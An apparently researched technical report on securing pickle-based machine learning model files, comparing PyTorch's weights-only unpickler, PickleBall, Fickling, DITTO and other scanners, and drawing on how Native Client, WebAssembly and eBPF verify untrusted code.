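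A check of names alone can still be sound, because G includes the results of permitted calls. But whoever writes the list has to work out in advance everything those calls can return, whereas a loader can inspect the actual object. Enforcing the list in the loader also removes any doubt about which bytes will run, because the program that checks the opcodes also executes them.

The main drawback of checking names at load time is that users find out whether a file is permitted only by loading it. By the time the loader reaches a forbidden name, it has already executed the earlier opcodes, so those have to be harmless too. A hub also can't enforce the list on its users' computers.

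If a restricted loader's list is closed, every file is harmless under that loader, even one full of attack code, because the loader stops before running the attack. A scanner could then correctly mark every file safe for that loader, and would be useful only for predicting which files will load.

### PyTorch's weights-only unpickler

PyTorch 1.13 introduced a restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, as an option. It mainly loads state dicts, which are dictionaries that map each parameter's name to its values. The loader is a rewritten pickle machine that, in PyTorch 2.6, supports 34 of pickle's 68 opcodes and raises an error on the others. The unsupported opcodes include those that import by extension number and the newer import opcode, which reads the name of the object to import from the stack.

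For the opcodes that could do harm, the loader makes these checks:

| What the opcode does | What the loader requires in version 2.6 |
|---|---|
| Imports a name | The name is in a table of permitted objects |
| Calls something | The callable is in the table |
| Restores an object's state | The object is a tensor, a parameter, an OrderedDict or another permitted type |
| Adds an item to a list | The object really is a list |
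| Sets an item in a dictionary | Nothing about the object's type |

The loader takes the object from the table and never imports a module itself, so a file can't use an import to run a module's code.

The default table contains number formats, tensor types, 13 functions that rebuild tensors, and a few general Python types such as OrderedDict and complex numbers. It includes a PyTorch function that rebuilds tensors from NumPy data but none of NumPy's own functions. According to a comment in the code, this is because PyTorch's developers don't control NumPy's functions and so can't vouch for what a future version will do.

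PyTorch made this loader the default in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025, according to Weekly Project News. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement on PyTorch's forum, mikaylagawarecki expected the change to "incrementally improve the safety" of loading, but warned that files containing a whole network object, rather than a state dict, would now fail to load. Users would have to grant extra permissions to load NumPy arrays and customized tensors.

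Adding to the list of permitted functions and classes weakens the guarantee. Each added class lets files create objects of that class and set their state, and any proof that the default list is closed doesn't cover the longer one. PyTorch's error message tells users to add a function or class only if they trust it. That advice is reasonable, but few people who just want to run a model can judge whether a new class is harmless in combination with everything already on the list.

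Kellas and colleagues found that, with the default list, the loader would reject at least one model in 219 (15.4%) of 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. The rejected models used only 36 different forbidden callables, so a fairly small extension of the list would admit most of them. It is less clear that a list with all 36 would be closed.

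PyTorch's documentation says that weights-only loading gives attackers fewer opportunities to run code but does not prevent denial of service, in which a file makes the program crash or hang. The developers try to prevent memory corruption (overwriting data that belongs to another part of the program) but say it may still be possible. A file can also load without trouble and produce an object that causes memory corruption later, when the user's code relies on the numbers in it.

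### Two flaws in the loader

Researchers have since reported at least two ways attackers could have got past this loader. Both came from errors of implementation, in which the software didn't do what the design required, rather than errors of principle, in which permitted calls combine to do harm even though the loader works as designed.

GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) records the first, known as CVE-2025-32434. In versions up to 2.5.1, a file could run arbitrary code even with weights-only loading switched on. Alexander Lent explained the cause in a comment on a bug report by Hanwate (2025), *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*. PyTorch still supported an old tar-based file format that it had no safe way to load, and it loaded these files without the restrictions even in weights-only mode. Since version 2.6, it has refused them in that mode. The allowlist was never applied to these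 files, so the flaw is not evidence about whether the functions on it are safe.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, is the memory corruption problem from January 2026. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, the loader didn't check that opcodes for setting dictionary items were acting on a dictionary, or that a block of stored numbers was as long as the file declared. An attacker could possibly use the resulting corruption to run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.

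This second case is closer to an error of principle. The missing type check, listed in the last row of the table above, means that property 3 failed for some objects a file could construct. Still, the developers could fix it by adding checks, without rethinking which functions to permit. Writing out the induction for this loader would probably have revealed the gap, because the proof requires showing that setting an item is harmless for every kind of object in G.

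Ji'an Zhou reported both flaws, and the two advisories appeared nine months apart. Other flaws may well remain. A full proof would take much more work, because it would have to cover the compiled code that handles tensors as well as the short Python program that reads opcodes.

### How PickleBall writes its lists

PyTorch uses the same list for every model, while PickleBall produces a separate list for each library. Kellas and colleagues observed that a benign pickle file calls functions only to rebuild objects. If the user knows which class of model to expect, the library's source code should therefore show which other classes and functions that model needs. The library is usually public, unlike the program that trained and saved the model.

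PickleBall produces two lists, one of callables that a file may import and a shorter one of callables that it may also invoke. It works like this:

1. Put the expected model class in a queue.
2. Take a class from the queue. If it has a `__reduce__` method, find the callable which that method returns, and add it to both lists. Then put the types of its arguments and of any saved state in the queue.
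3. If the class has no such method, add the class to the import list. Then put its subclasses and the types of its attributes in the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate the steps with a small library in which a `Model` class has one attribute, a `Tensor` that reads its weights from disk. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so a file may import it, and `Tensor` joins the queue. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method, so a file may import and call the function that the method returns. That function's argument is a plain-text filename, so it adds nothing to the queue, which is now empty.

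The example also shows a limit of the method, which identifies the callables a model needs without checking whether they are harmless. Every legitimate model in this library needs the function that reads weights, but the file's author chooses the filename passed to it. Whether the list is closed depends on what the function does when that filename points to something other than weights.

During loading, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the two lists. A file can create an instance of a class on the import list, but it can call only the functions on the second list. PickleBall also prevents files from renaming a callable to match a permitted one.

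If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall replaces it with a stub, an empty placeholder that records the missing name and raises a security error if anything tries to use it. This lets PickleBall load models containing leftovers from training, such as optimizer details, that aren't needed for predictions. The stub still raises errors after loading, so an attacker can't plant a forbidden function in the model and wait for the user's program to call it.

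### What PickleBall guarantees

Kellas and colleagues guarantee that PickleBall will never invoke a callable outside the list it is given. Their guarantee about the lists themselves depends on PickleBall having a correct syntax tree (a structured representation of the library's code) with correct type information. With these, PickleBall will block every callable that the model doesn't need and load every object that matches its class definition.

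No tool can, in general, work out every type in a Python program exactly from the source code. A variable can contain a number at one moment and a network layer the next, and a program can add attributes to an object that its class doesn't define. Kellas and colleagues therefore describe PickleBall's policies as "unsound and incomplete". Some lists include callables that no benign model needs, and others leave out callables that some benign models need.

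This admission is about whether the lists match what models need, not whether loading is safe. Even a list that matched perfectly would make loading safe only if it was closed. A list with unnecessary entries could also be closed if those entries were harmless.

PickleBall's lists contain many unnecessary entries. The models for the text search library FlagEmbedding import four callables and invoke two of them, but the lists for that library permit 773 imports and 61 invocations. Across the 16 libraries in the study, the import lists have 767 to 1,816 entries, and the invocation lists have 61 to 64.

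PickleBall also needed some manual work. The researchers edited a few lines of library code that their analysis software couldn't read, and copied type information to places where the software could find it. Much of PyTorch is compiled code that PickleBall can't analyze, so they covered that part with the list from PyTorch's weights-only unpickler. PickleBall's safety therefore depends partly on the safety of that list.

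### The test on 336 models

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones. The malicious set consisted of 82 from earlier studies of Hugging Face and two that the researchers had built to evade scanners. They counted a benign model as a success only if it loaded and gave the same result on a test input as it did without restrictions. They compared PickleBall with the weights-only unpickler and with two scanners, ModelScan and the runtime tool ModelTracer:

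| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |
| Weights-only unpickler | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |

ModelTracer missed so many because it raises an alarm for only four kinds of request to the operating system, and reading or writing a sensitive file isn't one of them.

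Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 malicious models, ran it in a sandbox and concluded that it was benign. If they are right, both restricted loaders blocked 83 malicious models and wrongly rejected one more benign one. PickleBall's acceptance rate would fall to 79.4% and the weights-only unpickler's to 62.1%, so the comparison would hardly change.

The overall rates depend heavily on which libraries are in the sample. The weights-only unpickler loaded every model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall's gains came entirely from those four, where it loaded 17 of 18 flair models but only 19 of 63 YOLO models. Without the YOLO models, PickleBall accepted 182 of 189 benign models, or 96%. It did slightly worse than the weights-only unpickler on one library, MeloTTS, where it loaded six of the eight models.

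Researchers disagree about why the YOLO models failed. Kellas and colleagues attribute the failures to the same class appearing under different names, which would be fairly easy to fix. Qin and colleagues point out that these models rely on customized or potentially harmful callables, including `getattr`. If `getattr` is the obstacle, the loader would have to check which attribute each file uses it to access, because permitting `getattr` by name isn't safe.

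Stubs seem to cause few problems. The researchers ran further tests on larger datasets for the four libraries whose models loaded with stubs. The models gave the same results as they did without restrictions and never triggered a security error. Loading took 1.75% longer in the median case.

The perfect score against malicious models is limited evidence that the list is closed. All of those models called functions that no legitimate model needs, so any allowlist without those functions would have stopped them. An attack built from permitted calls would show that a list isn't closed, but the people who made these models hadn't tried to build one.

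### Why Fickling's results conflict

Tests of Fickling have produced very different false positive rates. In September 2025, Trail of Bits reported that the tool caught every malicious file in a test and passed 99% of the clean ones. In 2026, Pradhan and colleagues found that it flagged 94.5% of 3,000 clean models, and Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of the clean models it could scan.

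The most likely explanation is that they tested different modes. *Fickling*'s PyPI page describes two. One, for machine learning, checks each import during loading against a list of callables from machine learning libraries, and users have to switch it on with a separate command. The other looks for signs of malicious behavior in any kind of pickle file.

| Test | Mode | Benign files passed |
|---|---|---|
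| Trail of Bits | Machine learning allowlist | 99% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | General safety check | 5.5% |
| Qin and colleagues | Apparently the general safety check | 0.5% |

Pradhan and colleagues say they called Fickling's general safety analysis function and don't mention the machine learning mode. Qin and colleagues don't name a mode, but they describe a default list that permits only a few built-in types, such as sets. That description doesn't match the machine learning list, which Trail of Bits compiled from the imports in 3,000 files from popular Hugging Face repositories.

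The two high false-positive rates are therefore poor evidence against the machine learning allowlist. They do show that users who run the general check on models, as two groups of security researchers apparently did, can expect many false positives.

Trail of Bits doesn't say whether its clean test files were separate from the 3,000 it used to write the list. If they overlapped, the 99% figure is probably too high for new models. It made the malicious files by inserting attack code into clean ones, so its test, like PickleBall's, probably didn't include attacks that use only permitted imports.

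Still, the acceptance rate is plausible, because Trail of Bits found that most popular models use the same few imports. Fickling's users can add imports to the list, and those who can't tell whether an import is safe can ask the developers to review it. A review is slower than letting users decide for themselves, but the developers are better able to judge.

### Attacks built from permitted calls

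Kellas and colleagues acknowledged that PickleBall doesn't stop a file from calling permitted functions in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. They compared this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program misuses functions already in it. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only unpickler, and left open whether one is possible.

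Kellas and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues studied restricted loaders written for other kinds of software and devised ways around their allowlists. The method works less well when a loader doesn't let files look up attributes or items repeatedly. Someone then has to read through the allowlist by hand to look for a weakness.

If files could look up attributes repeatedly, G would have to include much of the running program, and hardly any useful list would meet the closure condition. PickleBall and the weights-only unpickler both rule out such lookups by design.

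Other evidence is encouraging but indirect. Pradhan and colleagues tested 57 files that used the gadgets Liu and colleagues had found in common libraries. The weights-only unpickler stopped all 57, while PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan none. But Liu and colleagues had searched for functions missing from denylists, not for ways around allowlists. In 2026, Qin and colleagues knew of attacks that chain permitted functions in other settings, but knew of none that works with PyTorch's list.

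The lack of a known attack would be stronger evidence if many people had searched for one, and it isn't clear how many have. Kellas and colleagues call for an automatic way to determine whether someone could misuse a callable to get around an allowlist. Until such a method exists, a person has to examine the list.

Checking every entry looks manageable for PyTorch's default list. Most entries are number formats and tensor types, so the 13 functions that rebuild tensors probably need the most attention, and PyTorch's own developers control them. PickleBall's lists would take far longer. Each library has its own list, with hundreds of classes that a file may import but not call. Even these classes can run code, because creating an instance runs the class's `__new__` method. Most of these methods probably do nothing unusual, but a proof would have to cover them all, and somebody would have to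 recheck it whenever the library changed.

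## How have other executable formats been made checkable before they run?

Browsers and operating systems run untrusted code after a static check that is sound by design. The check rejects programs that are hard to analyze, proves only modest properties of the rest, and leaves everything else to runtime safeguards.

### Native Client

*Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a Google system for running machine code from any website inside a browser at nearly full speed. The system's validator checks that a program has no forbidden instructions, such as those that call the operating system, and that the processor can only reach instructions the validator has examined. It doesn't try to establish that the program is harmless.

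The second part is difficult because the code is for x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, so one file can contain several programs. Greg Morrisett, who helped develop the technique Google used, told The Register (2011) that checking all the possible readings was infeasible, and that the trick was to force the instructions into alignment.

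Native Client does this with a few rules:

- The program can't change its own code after loading.
- No instruction may cross an address that is a multiple of 32.
- A jump to a fixed address must land on the start of an instruction.
- A jump to a computed address must come directly after an instruction that rounds the address down to a multiple of 32.

For example, a five-byte instruction can't start at address 30, because it would cross address 32. The compiler fills the gap with instructions that do nothing and starts the five-byte instruction at 32. If the program later jumps to a computed address of 77, the rounding sends the processor to 64, where an instruction is certain to start.

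The validator reads the code once from start to end and lists the address where each instruction starts. Yee and colleagues prove that the processor only executes instructions that start at listed addresses. After any listed instruction, the processor can do one of three things. It can continue to the next instruction, which is on the list. It can jump to a fixed address, which the validator has checked is on the list. Or it can jump to a computed address, which is now a multiple of 32, and every multiple of 32 within the code is on the list because no instruction crosses one. The proof resembles the induction for a closed allowlist, with addresses in place of Python objects.

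No program can predict where every computed jump will go. The validator avoids the question by checking only that the rounding instruction is there.

These rules exclude nearly all ordinary x86 programs, since they ban even the standard instruction for returning from a function. Programmers therefore have to recompile their code with a modified compiler. Google changed fewer than 1,000 lines in the compiler and its companion tools, and nobody has to trust the modified tools, because the validator checks their output. In Yee and colleagues' tests, programs ran about 5% slower on average and at most 13% slower, and one program grew 57.5% in size. Adapting a video decoder of about 11,000 lines took roughly twenty extra lines.

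The validator has fewer than 600 statements. It can be this small partly because it doesn't need to check where the program reads and writes data, since the processor's memory protection confines those reads and writes to a 256-megabyte region. A trusted runtime provides services such as memory and threads, but no access to the user's files and no direct access to the network. Google also added an outer sandbox in case the inner one failed.

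### WebAssembly

Native Client restricted an existing format that had not been designed to be checked. Engineers from Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple then designed a new format, WebAssembly. In 2017, Google announced that it would phase out Native Client in most of Chrome in favor of WebAssembly. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) explains how browsers check WebAssembly code before running it.

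WebAssembly uses a stack, as pickle does, but every instruction has a declared effect on the types of the values there. The validator tracks only the types:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, as the validator records it |
|---|---|
| Push the integer 4 | integer |
| Push the integer 2 | integer, integer |
| Add two integers | integer |
| Call a function declared to turn an integer into a decimal number | decimal number |

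Filling in the last row of the equivalent table for pickle required outside knowledge. A WebAssembly file must declare the type of every function it calls, and the browser won't connect an outside function whose type doesn't match.

A WebAssembly program can jump only to the start or end of a block that contains the jump, and each block declares how it changes the stack. The validator therefore checks a loop's body once, however many times the loop will run. Haas and colleagues measured browsers validating 75 to 150 megabytes of code per second.

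Some checks can only happen while the program runs. Each time the program reads or writes memory, the browser checks that the address is within the program's own memory. When the program picks a function from a table by number, the browser checks that the number is valid and that the function has the expected type. If a check fails, the program stops.

According to WebAssembly's *Type Soundness*, a valid program respects its declared types, accesses only its own memory and has no undefined behavior. It may still run forever or produce meaningless results. Haas and colleagues say that at worst it can "make a mess of the data in its own memory".

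WebAssembly's guarantee doesn't cover the effects of functions supplied from outside the program. A WebAssembly program can't open a file or draw on the screen unless its host program supplies a function for that purpose, and Haas and colleagues place the effects of such functions outside WebAssembly's formal rules. A valid program can therefore delete files if its host supplies a function that does so. Pickle has the same gap, but a WebAssembly program can use only the outside functions its host supplies, while a pickle file under Python's default loader can use any function installed on the machine.

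### eBPF

Linux runs small programs in a format called eBPF inside its kernel, the core of the operating system. People use them for tasks such as filtering network traffic and measuring performance. A mistake in the kernel can crash the computer or give an attacker full control, so Linux checks each program with a verifier before running it.

The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and records the range each value could fall in. This is abstract interpretation with finer descriptions than "positive" and "negative". Suppose a program uses a number from a network packet as a position in a table with 16 entries, numbered from 0. The verifier rejects the program because the number could be too large. If the program first tests that the number is between 0 and 15, the verifier uses that range on the path where the test succeeds and accepts the program.

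The verifier also rejects loops it can't trace to the end and programs that would require it to examine more than a million instructions. By design, every program it accepts finishes, which Native Client and WebAssembly don't guarantee. But it also rejects many harmless programs, which developers then have to rewrite so it can check them.

An eBPF program can call only the functions that the kernel offers to programs of its kind. The verifier compares the arguments with a declaration of what the function accepts, and relies on the declaration for the result, rather than analyzing the function each time. If a function may return an empty result, the program has to check for that before using the result. The kernel's functions still make their own checks while the program runs, and Linux adds instructions to accepted programs so that, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero.

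The kernel's developers can write these declarations, which a sound pickle scanner would also need, because they control both the functions and the list.

### When the checkers were wrong

The eBPF verifier's method is sound as long as each range it calculates includes every value that could occur. In 2020 and 2021, researchers reported mistakes in how it calculated ranges for certain 32-bit operations (CVE-2020-8835 and CVE-2021-3490). Some ranges were too narrow, so the verifier accepted programs that could read and write kernel memory outside their limits. Attackers who were allowed to load eBPF programs could use this to take over the computer.

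The method is still valid, since correcting the calculations restored what it required. But users rely on code that implements the method, and that code can contain errors. Many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default, so the verifier is no longer the only barrier between an ordinary user and the kernel.

Yee and colleagues say that early tests of Native Client's validator exposed critical defects, and a contest Google ran in 2009 turned up more. They also found that unusual combinations of instruction prefixes could make some processors hang until someone switched the power off and on. The validator now accepts only prefixes known to be useful. A proof based on Intel's documentation of the instructions would not have caught the hangs, because the fault was in the processor.

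Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, tried to prove WebAssembly's type system sound using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Watt found that the draft rules were unsound in places, and they were then corrected. One of the flaws appeared when Watt added the interface to outside functions, which the earlier proof on paper had left out.

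### What the machine-checked proofs cover

After the rules were corrected, Watt completed a machine-checked proof that WebAssembly's type system is sound, along with a type checker that provably follows the rules. An archived version, Watt (2026), in *WebAssembly*, includes both. The checker needs a separate program to read the bytes of real files, and the proof doesn't cover that program. It also doesn't cover browsers' own validators and compilers.

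According to WebAssembly's *SpecTec has been adopted* (2025), the group responsible for the language voted to write future editions of its specification in SpecTec. WebAssembly has had a mathematically precise official definition from the start, so anyone attempting a proof has something definite to prove.

*RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) presents a replacement validator for Native Client, proved correct with the proof assistant Coq. The proof shows that if the validator accepts a program, and the system loads its code and data into separate regions, the program reads and writes only its permitted data and never jumps outside its own code. The proof covers 32-bit x86 code without floating-point instructions.

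It also depends on a mathematical model of the processor. Morrisett and colleagues compared their model with a real processor on more than 10 million executed instructions, but missed a bit they had copied wrongly from Intel's manual, in a form of an instruction that compilers rarely produce. They found the error only when they failed to prove that no sequence of bytes could mean two different instructions.

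The proof did not cover the version they expected people to use. They translated about 80 lines of Coq into C by hand so it would fit into Google's software, and compared the result with Google's validator on over two thousand small programs. The two always agreed. The translation could contain a mistake, but fewer than 100 lines of C are much easier to review than a whole loader and the libraries it uses.

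The eBPF verifier has a narrower proof. In *Verifying the Verifier* (2023), Vishwanathan and colleagues automatically checked the kernel's range calculations against a definition of soundness. They found bugs in older versions and proved the calculations sound in the newest version they examined. The proof covers the kind of code that failed in 2020 and 2021, but not the rest of the verifier.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

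All three systems combine a check before the program runs with protection while it runs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider help explain why in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). They treat a security policy as dividing all programs into those that comply and those that don't, and ask which policies each method can enforce.

| Method | What it does | A policy it can enforce |
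|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Accepts or rejects the program before it runs | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Execution monitoring | Watches the program and steps in before a violation | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer |
| Program rewriting | Changes the program before it runs | The program behaves as though a secret file didn't exist |

Static analysis can enforce a policy exactly if and only if the policy is decidable. Enforcing the second policy in the table exactly would require solving the halting problem, so static analysis can only enforce a stricter version that also rejects some compliant programs. A monitor can stop the program just before it writes to the protected part of the disk, so it doesn't need to predict what the program will do.

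A monitor can't enforce the third policy either, because detecting a violation would require comparing the program's behavior with what it would have done without the secret file. A rewriter can enforce the policy without that comparison by changing the program so that directory listings leave out the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program now complies.

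With one trivial exception, a monitor or a rewriter can enforce every policy that static analysis can, since either can run the static check first. But a monitor must be able to intervene in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program after another. If a program signals that it has finished with the resource and then uses it again, the monitor detects the violation only when that later use occurs, and by then another program may already have the resource.

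They class ordinary virus scanners as static analyses, and the part of Java that links code at run time as an execution monitor. By the same reasoning, PickleScan and DITTO are static analyses, while PyTorch's weights-only unpickler and PickleBall's loader are monitors. The loaders can therefore exactly enforce the rule that a file never calls anything outside the list, even when a name comes from an earlier call. A scanner has to reject some such files because it cannot determine whether they would have complied.

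Enforcing that policy exactly still doesn't rule out harm. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a mechanism that lacks the computing power to enforce a policy from one that can't observe the relevant events. The unpickler has the second problem because it can check each request to call a function, but not what a permitted function does before it returns. An operating-system monitor would detect the function opening a file, though it might not be able to determine whether the model needed that file.

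Native Client uses all three methods. The compiler rewrites the program by adding the rounding instructions, the validator statically checks that they are there, and the processor monitors memory access. Because the validator checks the rewritten program, its author can use any tools to do the rewriting.

### Formats no stronger than their checkers

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Bratus and colleagues, 2011) argues that designers should choose input formats simple enough for a recognizer to decide which inputs are valid, and that programs should recognize the whole input before acting on any of it. This approach is called language-theoretic security. Every program that accepts input has to recognize which inputs are valid, but no recognizer can always be right if the format can express arbitrary computations and validity depends on what they do.

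Pickle's opcodes pass the first test because a tool can list them in one pass, but the arguments passed to callables fail it because each callable has its own input format. For a function that runs Python source code, that format is the entire Python language. Pickle also fails the second test because the loader executes each opcode before reading the next.

A simple format isn't necessarily safe. A format whose only valid message is "delete everything" is very easy to recognize but still dangerous. The argument covers what a checker needs to interpret a file, but somebody still has to decide which requests are acceptable.

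### A checkable subset of pickle

None of these works proposes a checkable subset of pickle. But x86 code wasn't designed for checking either, and Native Client found a usable part of it that a small program could check. Applying the same methods to pickle suggests these rules:

1. The loader has a fixed table of callables. Each entry declares the types it accepts, the type it returns and any effect it has outside the model. The file can't add entries.
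2. The file writes out every imported name in full. It can't import by extension number or take a name from the result of a call.
3. No callable in the table looks up attributes by name, and none returns another callable.
4. A file can restore an object's state or add items to it only if the table says that this is harmless for objects of that type.
5. The checker and the loader use the same code to find the pickle program, and the loader starts only after the whole file has passed.

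A checker could then check pickle much as a browser checks WebAssembly. In the earlier OrderedDict file, the import has the type "a callable that takes nothing and returns an OrderedDict", and calling it produces a value of type "OrderedDict". Setting an item requires a dictionary, a key and a value, and all three are present. The checker doesn't need the dictionary's contents, and one pass is enough because the opcodes have no branches or loops.

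The fourth rule would have supplied the dictionary check missing from PyTorch's loader. Type checking can't establish whether a block of stored numbers is as long as the file declares, so the loader would still need to check lengths as it reads, just as browsers check memory addresses. It would also need limits on memory and time, because a short file can specify an enormous tensor.

Under these rules, the verdict is only as reliable as the table. Someone would have to verify that each declaration is true and that the entries together meet the closure condition. The table would also have to refer to specific versions of the code, or to code that the loader itself supplies.

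PyTorch's weights-only unpickler is fairly close to this subset. But it lacks declarations for its callables and a proof that they are harmless together, and it checks the file while loading it rather than beforehand.

More than half of existing pickle models would remain, judging by how many the unpickler accepted in tests by Kellas and colleagues. Most files of weights would remain, because they need little more than tensors, numbers, text and simple collections. Most files containing whole network objects would not, and neither would the YOLO models that call `getattr`.

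A library's developers could restore some of these by writing table entries for their own classes, as the kernel's developers do for their functions. Pickle would still lose its ability to save almost any object without advance preparation, because that ability prevents a checker from knowing what a file can do.

Native Client could reject nearly every existing program because programmers still had the source code and could recompile it. The equivalent for a model is to load it and save it in the permitted format. That is easy for developers who still maintain the model and trust their own file, but many models remain popular after their developers have moved on. Anyone else converting such a file must first extract the weights, and the simplest way is to load the file, which can run any malicious code in it.

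## Is imperfect scanning good enough in practice?

Imperfect scanning is good enough to stop careless attackers and to flag files for closer inspection, but it is not enough on its own when somebody loads a stranger's file on a computer with anything valuable on it. Between those cases, its value depends mostly on how many attackers adapt to the scanners, which nobody seems to have measured well.

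### The case for a filter

Hugging Face makes modest claims for its scanning. It says it would like to protect its community because some file formats are open to attack and the site has become a popular place to share models. *Malware Scanning* says that every upload triggers a scan and that users see a warning if any file in a repository is found to be unsafe. On its page about pickle, Hugging Face says that scanning is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, and that users remain responsible for checking what they load.

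The main practical advantage of scanning is that publishers don't have to do anything. A new format or loader helps only when people adopt it, but a hub can scan every file it already has. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by April 1, 2025, less than six months after its partnership with Hugging Face began.

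Most of the malicious models that researchers have collected are easy to catch. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* tested static scanners on the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues used for PickleBall. ModelScan, PickleScan and ModelAudit each caught at least 75 of them, so most must have used functions already on a denylist.

Malicious models also seem to be rare. The same study examined 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face over six weeks in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or about 1 in 2,600. It describes only two of the 41 as real-world malware. If a scanner catches 90% of attacks like these, a file that passes has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of being malicious. Spam filters are similarly useful without any proof that they catch all spam.

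This is a good argument as long as future attacks resemble the ones in the test and the scanner doesn't raise so many false alarms that people ignore them.

### DITTO's results

In its developers' own tests, DITTO did much better than ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling. Qin and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious files from these sources:

| Source | Benign | Malicious |
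|---|---|---|
| Popular files with no valid Hugging Face scan result | 685 | 0 |
| Popular files that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" | 21 | 0 |
| Kellas and colleagues' test set, with one label corrected | 253 | 83 |
| Files packaged so that scanners don't find the pickle data | 0 | 7 |
| Attacks through the extension registry | 0 | 2 |

DITTO leaves the final judgment to a language model, which can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers ran the whole test three times. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files each time and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones, or 0.7%.

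The test isn't fully independent of DITTO's design. The researchers had already studied 715 of the 1,051 files to find where existing scanners fail, and built DITTO to fix those failures.

In 13 of the 20 false alarms from the three runs, the record didn't contain enough information to show that the file was benign, so the language model flagged it as a precaution. In the other seven, the model's verdict contradicted its explanation. For one NVIDIA model, it described an ordinary reconstruction, found nothing malicious, and then called the file likely malicious. These contradictions all led to rejecting benign files, but nothing in the design prevents a similar contradiction from leading to accepting a malicious one.

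DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model does the judging. The default was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and two other versions changed only the model. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

Qin and colleagues describe those 24 files as obvious demonstrations, which do things like run a command that prints a message. Whether passing them is a mistake depends on what counts as harm. *I Don't Care How You Hide It* reports a similar result from running the 84 malicious models from Kellas and colleagues. Of these, 23 ran successfully but did nothing malicious, including 16 that only printed text. Most of DITTO's malicious files come from the same collection, so the two groups probably overlap a lot. If so, about a quarter of each test set shows that an attack is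 possible without carrying one out, and there is less evidence about attacks that do real damage than the totals suggest.

### Two less encouraging studies

SafePickle classifies a file by how often each opcode occurs in it. Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested it on 648 benign and 79 malicious files, labeled by hand after conversion to readable Python. The best version caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the benign ones. Judging by these percentages, the test set probably contained only 16 malicious files, so catching one more or one fewer would have changed the detection rate by about six points.

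The same classifier, applied to Kellas and colleagues' files, caught 93% of the malicious ones but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones. A classifier that learns what benign files usually look like will tend to reject benign files from libraries it hasn't seen, and new libraries appear all the time.

The paper nevertheless ranks SafePickle above PickleBall on these files, with F1 scores of 81% and 76%. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. But if the test covered all 255 benign and 82 malicious files that the paper lists, SafePickle's detection rates give an F1 score of about 59%, so the comparison looks doubtful. SafePickle takes under a thousandth of a second per file, which could make it useful for deciding which files a slower tool should examine first.

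In *Detecting AI Pickling*, Nice (2026) asked whether static analysis could serve as a certification gate, a check that decides which outside models a company admits to its internal collection. Nice built a set of clean and poisoned files in three common pickle-based formats and compared four tools (Python's own opcode lister, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan). Static screening could detect the inserted code, but some tools flagged too many benign models, and others let poisoned files through in particular formats. Nice concluded that a pass-or-fail policy based on a single tool is "brittle".

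### What zero misses in 92 can show

A perfect score on 92 files is compatible with a scanner that misses about 3% of attacks. Suppose DITTO misses a fraction p of all attacks of the kind in its benchmark, and that the 92 files are a random sample of those attacks. The chance of catching all 92 is (1 − p)^92. To find the largest p that a perfect score leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%:

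> (1 − p)^92 = 0.05 ⟹ p ≈ 0.032

If DITTO missed more than 3.2% of such attacks, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time. So the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3.2%, or about 1 attack in 31. Running the test three times didn't lower the bound, because the files were the same each time. Lowering it to 0.1% would take a perfect score on about 3,000 malicious files, far more than any of these studies had.

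The assumption of a random sample is a bigger problem than its size. The bound covers only new attacks drawn from the same population as the 92, which were mostly files that people had uploaded to Hugging Face before DITTO was designed. Researchers had built only 11 specifically to evade scanners: the nine in the last two rows of the table and two by Kellas and colleagues. For those 11 alone, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 24%. Even that bound is too low for attacks nobody has thought of yet, because DITTO's developers knew how all 11 worked.

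### What false alarms cost

Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle models in popular recent repositories. If nearly all of them are benign, the false-positive rates from the researchers' tests imply roughly these numbers:

| Scanner | False-positive rate | False alarms among 9,544 models |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 0.7% | about 67 |
| PickleScan | 25.4% | about 2,400 |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per file, the review would take about 11 hours for DITTO and 400 for PickleScan. One person could manage 11 hours of review, but a hub would struggle to keep up with 400 as new files arrive.

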